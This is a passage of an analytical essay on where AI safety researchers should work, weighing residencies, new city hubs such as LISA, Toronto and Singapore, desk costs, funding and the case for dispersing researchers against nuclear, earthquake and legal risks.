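Economists have better data on conferences. In *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (2019), Chai and Freeman studied 15 Gordon Research Conferences in biology from 1992 to 1995. Each brings 80 to 150 specialists to a remote site for a week, with one session at a time and informal activities in the afternoons. Chai and Freeman matched 1,254 attendees with scientists who didn't attend but had similar research topics, experience, publications, collaborations and citations. They then compared how often each group wrote papers with attendees in the five years before and after the conference.

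Scientists looking for collaborators may be more likely to attend conferences, which would make conferences look more useful than they are. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman replaced actual attendance with attendance predicted from how far scientists lived from the venue, how long they had been publishing and how typical their research was of the conference. They estimated that attending increased later collaborations with other attendees by 9.4 per cent among scientists who had never worked with another attendee, and by 19.5 per cent among those who had.

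The first figure, 9.4 per cent, is an increase in one plus the number of joint papers, because the calculation uses the logarithm of that sum. For someone who would otherwise have written none, the estimate means roughly 0.09 extra papers a year, or one for every eleven such attendees.

These results are less certain than they look. When Chai and Freeman analysed both groups together, they found a small decrease that could easily have been due to chance. Their correction also assumes that distance and experience affect collaboration only by changing who attends. That may not be true, since experienced scientists have other ways to find co-authors. The correction makes a large difference, because without it the estimated increase for people with no earlier ties was more than tenfold.

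Attendees' total collaborations rose by only about 2 per cent, a change that could have been due to chance. So the conferences may have changed who people worked with more than how much they collaborated. Similarly, a partnership formed at a residency isn't a pure gain if it replaces one the participant would have formed at home.

Other researchers have found similar effects where people had less control over whom they met. When a hurricane forced organisers to cancel a large political science meeting, the people who would have attended wrote fewer papers together. Scientists randomly put in the same breakout session were more likely to apply for a grant together. These cases make it more believable that even brief meetings matter.

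Longer contact probably helps more. Tham's *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* (2018) found that scientists who served together on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health cited each other more afterwards, for up to ten years, and that the effect was larger for pairs who had met more often. Two months in the same office gives people far more chances to talk than a conference does, but nobody has measured whether the benefit grows in proportion to the time spent together.

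A residency may also be worse than a conference at producing joint work, because its participants have less in common. The biologists in Chai and Freeman's sample had each applied to a meeting about one narrow subject, such as cell death. Prague's first residents worked on animal welfare, AI safety, forecasting and pandemics, among other things. They could still advise each other or become friends, but few would have had an obvious reason to write a paper together.

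Prague's second season was more like the conferences because it concentrated on rationality and related subjects. It also accepted teams, and Chai and Freeman found that people with existing ties gained most. But a team that already works together needs less help to meet, so this format may get more work done while introducing fewer strangers.

*Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*, a summary of Chai's research from ESSEC, the business school where she worked, claims that temporary meetings can bring benefits similar in quality to those of living near each other. Her study didn't include anyone whose work kept them living permanently near the other attendees, so it can't support that comparison. More usefully, the summary recommends short stays as a cheap way for managers to test a location before they commit to it. A funder could test a possible hub the same way, as long as someone checks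 afterwards whether anybody came back.

### Who can leave home for three months?

Temporary hubs suit people who work remotely, have no children and can keep or sublet a room at home. Of the 102 people who went to Mexico City, 91 came as visitors, and the organisers filled only about half of the planned full-length fellowships. They may have chosen to accept more visitors instead, though it is also likely that many people could spare a few weeks but not three months. Someone asked about attending only part of the Zanzibar programme, and a student at Georgetown University couldn't apply because it took place during term.

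The organisers told a parent that the Mexico City programme was suitable for families, but warned that the housing was in austere hotel rooms and asked them to write in about their needs. None of the announcements offered childcare or school places. A one-week conference would be far easier for most parents to attend.

Seasons are more useful to people who can't get a work visa for a permanent hub. The Prague organisers said that citizens of many countries outside the European Union could work there independently for three months without a visa, and that people from Eastern Europe and Asia often found Czech visas easier to get than British or American ones. Mexico's organisers expected that people from the United States, Europe and most of Latin America wouldn't need a visa. An Indian engineer who can't get an H-1B might therefore be able to spend a season in Prague, but would have to leave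 when it ended, and an employer in San Francisco would be no more able to hire them than before.

### What came after the first seasons?

AI safety has since provided much of the demand for temporary programmes. In February 2024, AmAristizabal was looking for people to share an office with the AI Futures Fellowship (*Coworking space in Mexico City*, 2024). The fellowship was a Mexican university's programme concerned only with AI, and its staff didn't intend it to build an effective altruist community. It shows that Mexico City could attract another residency a year later, but not that the first one led to it. A Mexican organiser also complained that the people proposing the office weren't listening to the local community, which is similar to what the participant had said about the first fellowship.

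Several temporary programmes recruiting for 2026 are in places that stay open all year, such as the fellowships run by MATS and Constellation and the residency at the EA Hotel. Someone who makes a good contact there can come back later and find the office and some of the same people still there, which a resident of Nassau or Fumba couldn't count on.

The hotel also asks departing residents for better evidence than a satisfaction score. CEEALAR's *End of Stay Report* is a survey meant to show funders which projects residents have completed and which skills they have improved. But they fill it in before they leave, when it is too early to know which projects and working relationships will last. Sending the same questions again a year later would take little effort.

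## Should AI safety open permanent hubs in more cities?

Some people in AI safety want permanent shared offices in more cities, so that researchers can work near others in the field without traveling to a residency. The main proposal is *There should be more AI safety hubs*. It dates from 2025 or later, since it mentions Mox, a shared office in San Francisco that had been running for about a year in March 2026, according to Manifund's *One year of Mox and fundraising for year 2* (2026).

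The post uses a map of technology workers in North America to identify seven cities with many of them but no AI safety hub: Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. In each city, a shared office would house new AI safety organisations, even as they grew. It would also have desks for independent researchers, academics, students, and individuals or whole teams working remotely for organisations elsewhere. Its staff would coordinate the city's groups and events.

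The post gives four reasons why opening permanent hubs in more cities might be a bad idea. People who can set up a good office have other valuable things to do, an office needs users before it can attract more, offices cost money, and new hubs might draw people away from places where they would do better work.

*AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, by the founder of an AI safety hub in Lisbon, suggests a way to start offices faster. An experienced founder would move to a city for three to six months and set up a hub with a local person, who would own the project from the beginning and receive a competitive local salary. The founder would move on to another city and keep advising the first hub from abroad. Candidate cities include Seoul, Kyiv and Jakarta.

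### What have the newer offices done?

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) has the longest record of the newer offices. It opened in September 2023, partly for people who were reluctant or unable to move to the Bay Area, according to Fox, Brozowski and colleagues in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. Its early residents included Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. It also housed training programmes and researchers who worked remotely for universities and companies.

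Residents later got jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute. LISA also lists papers by people who mainly worked from its office. One found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A" (the "reversal curse"). But LISA selects people with a record of good research, and many of them would have written papers somewhere else.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of this. Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* lists a grant of $237,000 in November 2023. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* lists a second grant of £563,600, and Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a third of £1,268,000 in March 2025. Open Philanthropy also gave £640,000 over two years for a London coworking space. The four grants total about $3.4 million.

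Toronto's office grew out of a meetup. According to *The Remarkable Story of AIGS Canada*, in the summer of 2022 Canada had a couple of local groups and a few dozen people who wanted to work on the dangers of advanced AI, including Mario Gibney, who had founded the Toronto AI Safety Meetup. A year later, a grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Canada* (2023) paid for a one-year lease on an office in the city for about 15 people.

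Trajectory Labs, the non-profit that developed from Gibney's meetup, has run an office in Toronto since 1 January 2025. More than 30 people were using it when the organisation announced itself. Membership was free, and there were community lunches twice a week. Some members worked remotely for organisations such as Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, while others were students or changing careers.

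The launch party of the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) drew 112 people. Its first members included people from the AI safety research organizations FAR.AI, Apart Research and Truthful AI. The company behind it dates from December 2025, according to scam.sg, which compiles business records. SASH's part-time chief operating officer, raymundbermejo, says it also briefs civil servants and shares its site with Lorong AI, a meeting place for people who work on AI.

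Los Angeles has had a harder time. In 2025 Kristina Vaia asked for money to start a community there, on a Manifund page titled *AI Safety Los Angeles (AISLA)*. An AI safety event in the city had recently attracted 127 registrations, but she had no collaborators. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether she knew of specific people who would join, to help him judge the "latent demand". Vaia named university clubs, local companies and overlapping communities, but few individuals.

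Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS and co-founder of LISA, gave Vaia a grant. About six months later, she reported that she had replaced academic-style discussions with more social events, and that attendees had become more varied and more engaged. The project was still a community group and had no office.

### Who would run them?

LISA's experience suggests that good managers are scarce but that most don't need to be AI safety researchers. In early 2025 an advert on Fox's LessWrong page offered £95,000 to £125,000 for a chief executive, and possibly more for an exceptional candidate. LISA had earlier put its basic running costs at about £8,000 a year per office place, so the salary would have paid for 12 to 16 places.

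Of the four paid staff named in LISA's funding request, only Fox, the research director, was a technical AI safety researcher. He was finishing a doctorate at Oxford, so helping to run the office did take some of his time away from research. But the operations director had managed financial technology companies, and the office manager came from hospitality and events. An AI safety office can hire people like them without taking anyone away from research.

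The founder's role is probably harder to fill. A founder has to persuade the first researchers to come, decide who gets a desk and convince a funder that the hub will last. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* lists the shortage of founders as one of its biggest bottlenecks. It aims for at least four new hubs in a year and suggests spending about six months in each city, so even this small programme would need two founders willing to move twice a year.

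A written guide could save founders time on things like venues, websites and course material, and the author is already working on one. But one reader thought a visiting founder was the wrong solution, arguing that a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, and that experienced organisers could pass on everything else through the programmes that already advise new groups. This seems right for a city with a capable organiser, but it doesn't help much where nobody has come forward, which is the situation the proposal is meant for.

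### Would anyone use the desks?

The offices in London, Toronto and Singapore avoided the chicken-and-egg problem by opening with people who already had work to do. In London, LISA could count on regular groups from MATS, because two of LISA's founders ran that programme and two LISA staff had worked on the London part of it. Toronto and Singapore had people with remote jobs at organisations abroad. Remote employees are the easiest first members for a new office because they already have a salary and may otherwise have to work from home.

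So before signing a lease in one of the seven North American cities, such as Dallas, an organiser could list everyone there who already works on AI safety at least half-time and ask how many days a week each would use a desk. If 15 people say three days, about nine will be in on an average weekday, enough for lunch with colleagues from other organisations. If only three people say so, the office will often be nearly empty. A map of technology workers shows where many people could one day enter the field, but not how many would use an office next month.

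Event attendance is a poor substitute for this list. The Los Angeles event had 127 registrations, even though its co-organiser at BlueDot Impact said he had spent no more than half an hour on it. This shows that people there will give up an evening to hear about AI safety. But most of them presumably had jobs in other fields, and someone who works in another field has no use for a weekday desk among researchers, even if they are curious about AI.

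Japan has the same gap. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* describes a community there that hasn't become a continuous hub, while the AISafety.com directory *In-person AI safety communities* rates Tokyo's group as very active. Both can be right, because the Tokyo group meets monthly to study research papers, which people can do for years without an office.

### What does a desk cost?

The newer offices plan to spend around $10,000 a year per person, as the table shows.

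| Office | Yearly cost | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices, Berkeley | $1.4 million | 140 with access, about 40 in a typical week | $10,000 or $35,000 |
| LISA, basic plan | $1.22 million | Room for 120 | $10,200 |
| Toronto, 2023 lease | $135,000 | About 15 expected | $9,000 |
| Trajectory Labs | $250,000, if the grant covers one year | About 30 | $8,300 |

The Trajectory Labs figure comes from a grant, listed by Open Philanthropy, that also covers events, so the office alone costs less. Lightcone looks as cheap per person as LISA if everyone with access is counted, but more than three times as expensive if only regular users are. LISA's figure assumes that the office is full, and would double to about $20,000 if half the places were empty. So an office in Atlanta might cost more per person than one in London even if its rent were cheaper.

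These sums are small compared with what researchers earn. If an employer spends $120,000 a year on someone, an office that costs $8,300 pays for itself by making that person 7 per cent more productive. That seems plausible for people who find it hard to concentrate at home, though nobody has measured it for these offices. An office can also have costs beyond the basics. LISA wanted $2.28 million a year to subsidise desks for individuals and new organisations, and $3.74 million if it also paid for ten research fellows.

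Organizers can start with something cheaper than a permanent hub. The directory lists free office space for AI safety at the University of Sydney and an office in Zurich that AI safety workers share with other effective altruists. Sharing an office makes it easier to fill, and if too few people come, the host can use the space for something else.

According to the post, money isn't the main constraint on AI safety, and the grants for London and Toronto support this. But both offices depended heavily on the same funder, a smaller version of the problem with FTX in the Bahamas. LISA charges long-term residents what they can afford, and Trajectory Labs now charges $5 for some events, according to Trajectory Labs' *Toronto AI Aligners*. Fifty people paying $5 every week would bring in $13,000 a year, about a twentieth of Trajectory Labs' grant.

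### Would new offices weaken the old hubs?

A new office in Denver, for example, could do harm if it keeps people there who would have done better research in Berkeley. The harm depends on how many members would otherwise have moved and how much better their work would have been.

Suppose a researcher produces one unit of useful work a year in Denver and 1.3 in Berkeley. The field loses 0.3 units a year when a Denver office persuades someone not to move to Berkeley, but gains a whole unit when the office brings in someone who would never have joined the field. Before counting rent, the office is worthwhile if it brings in at least one new person for every three it keeps from moving. Even if people were twice as productive in Berkeley, one new person would make up for one who stayed.

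The calculation leaves out how much each newcomer helps colleagues already in Berkeley, which would make staying in Denver look worse. It also omits the difficulty of working together when an organisation splits its staff between cities. But the existing hub loses nothing when someone who wouldn't move anyway gets a desk near home.

New offices may even supply the old hubs with staff. Some of LISA's residents went on to jobs at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the founder in Lisbon expects employers in London or San Francisco to hire away some of the best local organisers.

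### Did the offices add people to the field?

An office adds a researcher to its city if it keeps someone who would have left, or recruits someone who would never have entered the field. It adds little if it only gives a desk to someone who has moved from another hub. Keeping a researcher in Toronto who would have moved to London strengthens Toronto, but the field would have had that researcher anyway. If the researcher would otherwise have taken a job at a bank, the field gains too.

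None of the offices seems to have published figures that separate these cases, so the evidence is mostly about who the members are.

Trajectory Labs probably has the strongest claim to be recruiting people into AI safety. It was open to students and to professionals leaving other careers, and at least one career changer was finishing a MATS extension programme. Its remote workers already had jobs in the field, so the office didn't recruit them, though it may have made them more productive or less likely to leave.

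LISA seems to do all three. It gives Londoners a place to work and houses programmes that bring people to the city, partly because Britain's immigration rules are easier than America's. Fox and colleagues were especially concerned about people who finish a training programme or doctorate and can't find a job in AI safety. An office that supports someone like this for another six months, until a job appears, may keep a researcher in the field that has already paid to train them. But London was a hub long before LISA opened, so LISA's success is weak evidence of what would happen in Dallas.

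Singapore's office relies more on people from elsewhere. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* announced a first programme from 21 September to 4 December 2026, with housing, travel and 5,000 Singapore dollars a month for people who relocate. Applicants need a record of strong technical work, so the programme will mostly attract people who could already do research. It could still add to the field if it takes people who can't get visas for Britain or the United States, or if some fellows settle in Singapore.

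People at an AI safety hub in Singapore could apply for jobs at FAR.AI, which has opened its first international office there (*FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*). An employer gives people a much stronger reason to stay than a coworking space does, because it pays them a salary.

The founder had the impression that interested people were already in Lisbon and "just needed somewhere to go". If they went on to do AI safety work, the hub would have recruited them to the field. But *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* would measure its success partly by whether at least five people from each city got into further fellowships or jobs. The programme would meet that target even if all five left for London and the city gained nobody. The field might still be better off, but a funder who wanted a lasting office in Bucharest would need to count how many people were still working there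 two years later.

### What will funders pay for?

Coefficient Giving is willing to pay for offices but doesn't seem to have published a list of cities where it wants them. Its programme for building the field invites proposals for many kinds of project, including coworking and event spaces, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. Grants have no fixed size but average about $300,000, often spread over several years. Applications are open until further notice.

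A grant of that size would have covered Trajectory Labs for a year at its earlier rate, or a quarter of LISA's basic budget. So a small office in Seattle could plausibly ask for an ordinary grant, but an office for 120 people would need an unusually large one.

An open call favours places where somebody is ready to apply, as the EA Infrastructure Fund did in 2021. A funder can avoid this by looking for gaps and recruiting people to fill them, and Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction for some of its work. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance closed in January 2026, and it said more of its staff would look for important gaps themselves. It was referring to gaps in governance work, though, which may not include the lack of an office in a city such as Seoul.

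Smaller donors can take chances on places that a large funder might overlook. Kidd's grant to Los Angeles, for example, went to an organiser with no collaborators and little published record. But Kidd already co-ran MATS and sat on LISA's board. If the same few people decide which new cities get money, a city's chances may depend on whether one of them knows somebody there.

### Should the office or the group come first?

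A reader of *There should be more AI safety hubs* asked whether people should open hubs before there is clear demand or wait for it. The reader thought Boston was long overdue for a hub and that Seattle should get one once it had more momentum.

Toronto's hub grew in stages, from a meetup to an office for about 15 people and then to one for more than 30. At each step the organisers could see who was turning up before they asked for more money. But this took more than two years, and *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* argues that the field can't wait for local people to organise themselves if powerful AI may arrive soon. Its author would consider the programme worthwhile even if only half the new hubs survived.

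A trial period could make failed hubs much cheaper. Suppose a funder opens offices in four cities at $250,000 each, and two close after a year. The funder has spent $1 million, or $500,000 for each surviving office. Suppose instead that the funder first pays an organiser in each city $40,000 to run events and borrow desks for six months, then opens offices only in the two cities where people keep coming. The total is $660,000, or $330,000 for each surviving office.

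The trial adds a six-month delay for offices that would have succeeded anyway. It could also rule out a city where people would have come to a proper office but not to borrowed desks. Both problems seem smaller than the risk of paying for an empty office, especially since the organiser can start courses and events during the trial.

Opening an office before a local group forms can be reasonable when an employer brings its own staff. If FAR.AI moved ten people to a city, they would need somewhere to work from the first day, and the spare desks could help a local group form around them. Organisers in Seattle or Denver might get an office sooner by persuading one AI safety organisation to open a branch than by holding monthly meetups for another year.

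## Would spreading researchers out protect the field from a regional disaster?

New hubs could also protect the field from a regional disaster. If most AI safety researchers live around Berkeley, a regional shock such as an earthquake, a nuclear strike or a change of law could stop much of the field's work. With more hubs, researchers elsewhere could carry on.

Effective altruists have worried about such events for years, but often when deciding where one person or organisation would be safest. In 2020 a MIRI employee listed staff's considerations about leaving the Bay Area, including the risk of nuclear attacks and of violence suddenly becoming more acceptable. In 2021 MIRI also wanted to avoid places where people might turn against technology companies or the rich. But it was looking for a single campus, so even if moving there made a disaster less likely, a disaster at the new site could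 still have stopped all of MIRI's work.

*Where would we set up the next EA hubs?*, a 2022 comparison of 21 possible hubs, says that a great-power war would especially endanger Washington, London, Paris and Berlin, and that Switzerland, Latin America, Australia and Africa would probably be safer. This is a reason to prefer Zurich to London, but not to split people between them.

In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025) came closer to the insurance argument. She wanted backups for individuals, organisations, regions and countries, and thought a fragmented field might be an advantage, but she was writing about disasters caused by AI, not about where researchers should live.

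### What does spreading out change?

Suppose 1,000 researchers live in one city, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster destroys it and kills them all. The table shows what happens if they split evenly among more cities, each with an independent 1 per cent risk.

| Cities | People in each | Average deaths a year | Chance of losing everyone | Chance of losing anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
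| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 250 | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |

If each city has an independent 1% chance of a disaster that kills every researcher there, spreading researchers from one city across four cuts the chance of losing everyone from 1% to one in 100 million. It also raises the chance of losing at least one city's researchers from 1% to about 3.9%. The expected number of deaths stays the same.

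If losing all 1,000 people is exactly four times as bad as losing 250, the two arrangements are equally risky, and the single city is better if people there work better together. Spreading out is therefore better only if losing everyone is much more than four times as bad as losing a quarter. This is plausible, since survivors can train new people and remember which approaches failed. If nobody survives, newcomers have to start from whatever the researchers wrote down.

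For example, suppose that losing a quarter of the researchers sets the field back one year, losing half sets it back three, and losing all of them sets it back 20. The average loss is then 0.2 years of progress each year if everyone is in one city, and about 0.04 if they are spread across four. If working apart makes everyone 5 per cent less productive, the field loses 0.05 years of progress each year by spreading out but avoids losing 0.16, so spreading out is worthwhile.

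But 1 per cent is a very high yearly risk for the destruction of a city. With the same assumptions, dispersal is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is above about 0.3 per cent. That threshold falls to about 0.026 per cent if a total loss would set the field back by 200 years. Both thresholds are calculated from invented inputs.

The protection shrinks quickly if one event can hit several cities. Suppose each city still has a 1 per cent risk, but a tenth of that risk comes from a war that would destroy all four. The chance of losing everyone is now about 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the risk with one city but 100,000 times the risk with four cities whose risks are independent. Adding more cities doesn't help unless they would escape the war. If half the risk is shared, spreading out only halves the chance of losing everyone.

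The field is also already spread across more than one city, since some of its jobs are in London. If the risks are independent, adding a second city cuts the chance of a total loss by a factor of 100, so much of the possible protection is already in place.

What remains depends on the hazard.

| Hazard | Main harm to researchers | Where a second base would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in the Bay Area | Interrupted work and damaged homes, probably few deaths | Outside the region |
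| Nuclear war | Deaths, possibly in several hubs | Away from likely targets |
| Stricter immigration law | Blocked hiring, and some people may have to leave | In another country |
| Closure of a host institution | Lost jobs and a broken-up team | At another institution, perhaps in the same city |

### How likely is a nuclear attack on a hub?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, effective altruists debated whether to leave big cities. In March, Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a good track record, combined estimates from eight people, some from outside the group. The combined estimate was that a person in London had a 24 in a million chance of dying in a nuclear explosion in the next month.

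The calculation multiplied four probabilities:

- a 0.067 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO;
- an 18 per cent chance that it would reach London;
- a 25 per cent chance that a well-informed person wouldn't get out in time;
- a 78 per cent chance that someone still there would die.

For a person with 50 years left, this came to about ten hours of life lost on average. The forecasters put the risk in San Francisco at 12 to 16 in a million. They advised people to stay, because the lost work and hassle of leaving would outweigh the risk avoided. A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast put the risk about ten times higher, partly because the expert doubted people would get out in time.

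In an October update, when the war was going badly for Russia, Samotsvety (2022) gave an average estimate of about 0.02 per cent for the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London in the next one to three months, and recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Individual forecasters' estimates of the chance that London would be hit within a month if nuclear conflict spread to NATO ranged from 0.2 to 99.85 per cent.

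*Overreacting to current events can be very costly*, an EA Forum post from around the same time, predicted that effective altruists would lose more by fleeing than they gained in safety. It argued that people leaving San Francisco could be nearly as safe in Santa Rosa, a smaller city to the north, as in the mountains, and could work much more easily there. A commenter found it odd that so many people were discussing their own escape and almost nobody was discussing how to protect everyone else.

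These forecasts were for a particular crisis, so they are of little use for estimating the risk now. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.26 and 0.05 per cent a year over about 20 years.

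The risk to any one hub should be lower than the overall risk, which the experts divided fairly evenly among five conflicts, including those between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. Suppose two-fifths of the overall risk comes from conflicts between Russia and NATO and between China and the United States, and that any such war would destroy Berkeley. The yearly risk to Berkeley from these conflicts is then about 0.1 per cent according to the experts and 0.02 per cent according to the superforecasters. Both are below the 0.3 per cent needed to justify dispersal in the earlier example, but the experts' figure would justify it if a total loss would set the field back by 200 years.

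These estimates are uncertain too. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack in the next ten years. None happened, but that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since something with a 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen. Benton (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* that a Lancet commission of 37 experts placed those two threats at the top of 17 threats to human health up to 2100. But the commission's ranking doesn't include probabilities, so a funder can't use it to work out how likely an attack on Berkeley is.

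Even if the risk is high, spreading people across the existing hubs may not help much. San Francisco, Washington and London are all likely targets in a full-scale war between Russia and NATO. A base in New Zealand or Argentina would be more likely to survive, but its staff would be far from most of their colleagues. A war that destroyed the Bay Area would also destroy many of the AI companies whose systems the researchers are trying to make safe, so although the field would suffer a terrible loss, it might have more time to rebuild.

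### What would an earthquake do to Berkeley?

The Hayward Fault runs along the east side of San Francisco Bay and passes under or near the University of California's football stadium in Berkeley. Its last major earthquake was in 1868. EARTH Magazine's *The most dangerous fault in America* gives the average interval between major earthquakes as about 161 years, plus or minus 65, which is roughly a 0.6 per cent chance per year if every year is equally risky.

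This is much higher than the estimated risk of nuclear attack, but an earthquake would kill a far smaller share of the people in the region. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the fault could kill as many as 800 people and injure 18,000, according to United States Geological Survey (USGS) modelling reported in KTVU's *Next quake on Hayward Fault would be disastrous, researchers say*. More than 7 million people live in the region, so about one in 9,000 would die. Among 1,000 researchers with the same risk as everyone else, the average number of deaths would be about 0.1. Berkeley is close to the fault, but even if the risk there were ten times higher, the average would be about one death.

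The larger problem would be getting back to work. In USGS's *The HayWired Earthquake Scenario*, damage to homes, workplaces or neighbourhoods affects more than half a million employees, 14 per cent of the region's total. Phone and internet services take days to weeks to recover, electricity takes weeks, and gas and water take months. Some regional rail stations stay closed for years.

Suppose an earthquake stopped all 1,000 researchers from working for six months, which is probably far too pessimistic. The field would lose 500 person-years of work. At a 0.6 per cent yearly risk, the average loss is three person-years a year. If dispersal made everyone 5 per cent less productive, the field would lose 50 person-years a year. Researchers therefore have little reason to leave Berkeley just to avoid interruptions from earthquakes.

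An earthquake could do more lasting damage by making people leave. The region already has a housing shortage, and the earthquake in the scenario could displace hundreds of thousands of people. The economy of Alameda County, which includes Berkeley, could take close to a decade to return to its earlier path. If enough researchers moved away while their homes were unusable, the others would have less reason to stay, and the hub could collapse even if everyone survived.

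Existing hubs elsewhere would help in that case, because people who left could join colleagues in London or Boston instead of scattering. But they wouldn't need to have lived apart beforehand to do this.

### Can a community survive a new law or a lost host?

Immigration law applies to a whole country, so moving some researchers to a second American city would not protect the field from changes to it. When the $100,000 visa fee made it harder to bring new staff to Berkeley, an organisation that already had an office in London or Toronto could have hired some of those people there.

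This kind of shock kills nobody and usually leaves existing staff in place, so a foreign office helps mainly by letting hiring continue.

Host institutions can fail people too. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that helped make the city a centre for effective altruism, closed in April 2024. It was part of the university's philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Its researchers kept their knowledge and could still work, but they lost a shared employer and an institution that had taken almost two decades to build.

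Moving half of the institute to another city wouldn't have solved this problem if the same faculty still controlled both halves. Making the institute a separate legal entity, perhaps a nearby charity, would have protected it better. Being in a hub can also help after a closure, because staff can look for other work nearby.

Four offices on four continents still share a serious risk if the same funder pays for all of them, because a funder's collapse can do much wider damage than a host's, as FTX's did.

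### Are there cheaper forms of insurance?

Organisations can prepare for many of these events without moving. In the USGS scenario, property damage, utility outages and supply problems cost California $44 billion in the first six months, but businesses could cut this to $25 billion with measures such as changing suppliers and working overtime to catch up. A research organisation should be able to keep working more easily than most businesses, because many of its staff can work from anywhere with electricity and an internet connection. It could keep copies of its data outside the region and agree in advance where people will work if the office is closed.

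Data isn't enough if only one person understands it. Each organisation could name a successor in another city and make sure that person can access the accounts, pay staff and explain the research to newcomers. If every researcher spent two working days a year writing down what a successor would need to know, the field would lose about 1 per cent of its working time, compared with 5 per cent in the dispersal example. The notes would also help when someone resigns or falls ill.

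Evacuation plans let people stay together in ordinary years and leave when the danger rises. Samotsvety's March forecast assumed that three-quarters of well-informed people would escape, which cut their estimated risk to a quarter of what it would have been. But the expert reviewer thought people were about three times as likely to be trapped as the forecast assumed. A plan also can't help much if a false alarm starts a war without warning.

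People also have to decide when to come back. In a discussion under *Nuclear preparedness guide*, a reader could think of no clear signal to return beyond obvious ones such as the end of the war, and expected each extra week away to be a greater burden. Another Forum user thought most of the danger would come within a couple of weeks of the first nuclear use, so people could return soon after that period if nothing else had happened. A rule like this might keep a short evacuation from becoming permanent.

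A commenter under *Best countries during nuclear war* argued that the best country is the one a person will actually go to, since a visa might take a month or the trip might bankrupt them. Another effective altruist took the milder precaution of moving to the suburbs, where housing is usually cheaper and a strike on the city centre is less likely to kill residents.

FTX alleged a much more extreme plan in a lawsuit it brought in July 2023, after its bankruptcy. According to the suit, Sam Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation exchanged a memo about buying Nauru, a small island country in the Pacific. The plan was allegedly to build a bunker there to "ensure that most EAs [effective altruists] survive" an event that killed at least half of humanity (Schwartz, 2023, *Sam Bankman-Fried's brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*).

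This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the complaint devotes only a couple of sentences to it. The complaint doesn't show that Sam Bankman-Fried knew about the memo or that anyone tried to carry out the plan. The idea is also weak as insurance, because most effective altruists live thousands of miles from Nauru and would need plenty of warning and a working airport to reach the bunker. Those who got there would be concentrated on one small island.

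A small second base could protect the field's knowledge while sacrificing much less work than an even split. Suppose 950 researchers stay in Berkeley and 50 live elsewhere. If each place has an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of losing everyone is still only one in 10,000. If only those 50 are 5 per cent less productive, the field loses 2.5 person-years of work each year, rather than the 50 it would lose if all 1,000 were. It loses nothing if those 50 would never have lived in Berkeley anyway.

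Fifty people couldn't quickly replace 950, but they could train others if they already understood the work. AI safety has more than 50 people outside the Bay Area. A funder worried about disasters could start by paying a few of them to learn how Berkeley's most important projects work and to keep copies of what they would need to continue the projects.

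## What has economics found about the gains from clustering?

How much a field loses by spreading its researchers out depends on how much less productive they are apart. Economists have tried to measure how clustering affects the productivity of inventors, factories and academic scientists. None of the main studies covers AI safety researchers or effective altruists.

The gains from clustering are hard to measure because talented people tend to go where other talented people already are, which economists call selection. Because of selection, inventors in Silicon Valley could file more patents than inventors in Ohio even if location made no difference to anyone's work. Economists also try to measure spillovers, the benefits people get from their neighbours' knowledge without paying for them.

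### How much more do inventors patent in a larger cluster?

The best-known estimate comes from *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which used data on 109,846 American inventors and on patents filed between 1971 and 2007. Moretti defines a cluster as everyone who patents in one research field in one city. The ten largest clusters in computer science held 69 per cent of the field's American inventors, and the ten largest in semiconductors held 77 per cent.

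Moretti's main result is an elasticity of 0.0676 for the most prolific tenth of inventors, which means that a cluster 1 per cent larger goes with about 0.07 per cent more patents per inventor. A cluster twice as large goes with about 4.8 per cent more (2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048), so an inventor who would have filed 20 patents over a decade files about 21. A cluster ten times as large goes with about 17 per cent more patents per inventor.

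A gain of 5 per cent per doubling is small for one person but adds up across a country. Moretti calculated that the United States would produce about 11 per cent fewer patents a year if all the clusters within each field were the same size.

Suppose a field has 900 inventors in one city and 100 in another, and 400 move from the larger city to the smaller so that each has 500. Inventors in the smaller city become more productive, and those in the larger city become less productive. Because more inventors started in the larger city, total output falls by about 2.5 per cent. The national loss is bigger because real fields have many cities, most of them tiny compared with the largest.

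### Do clusters cause the extra patents?

Moretti compared each inventor with herself in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting differences in talent between inventors. He also controlled for differences between firms, between cities in each year, and between fields in each year.

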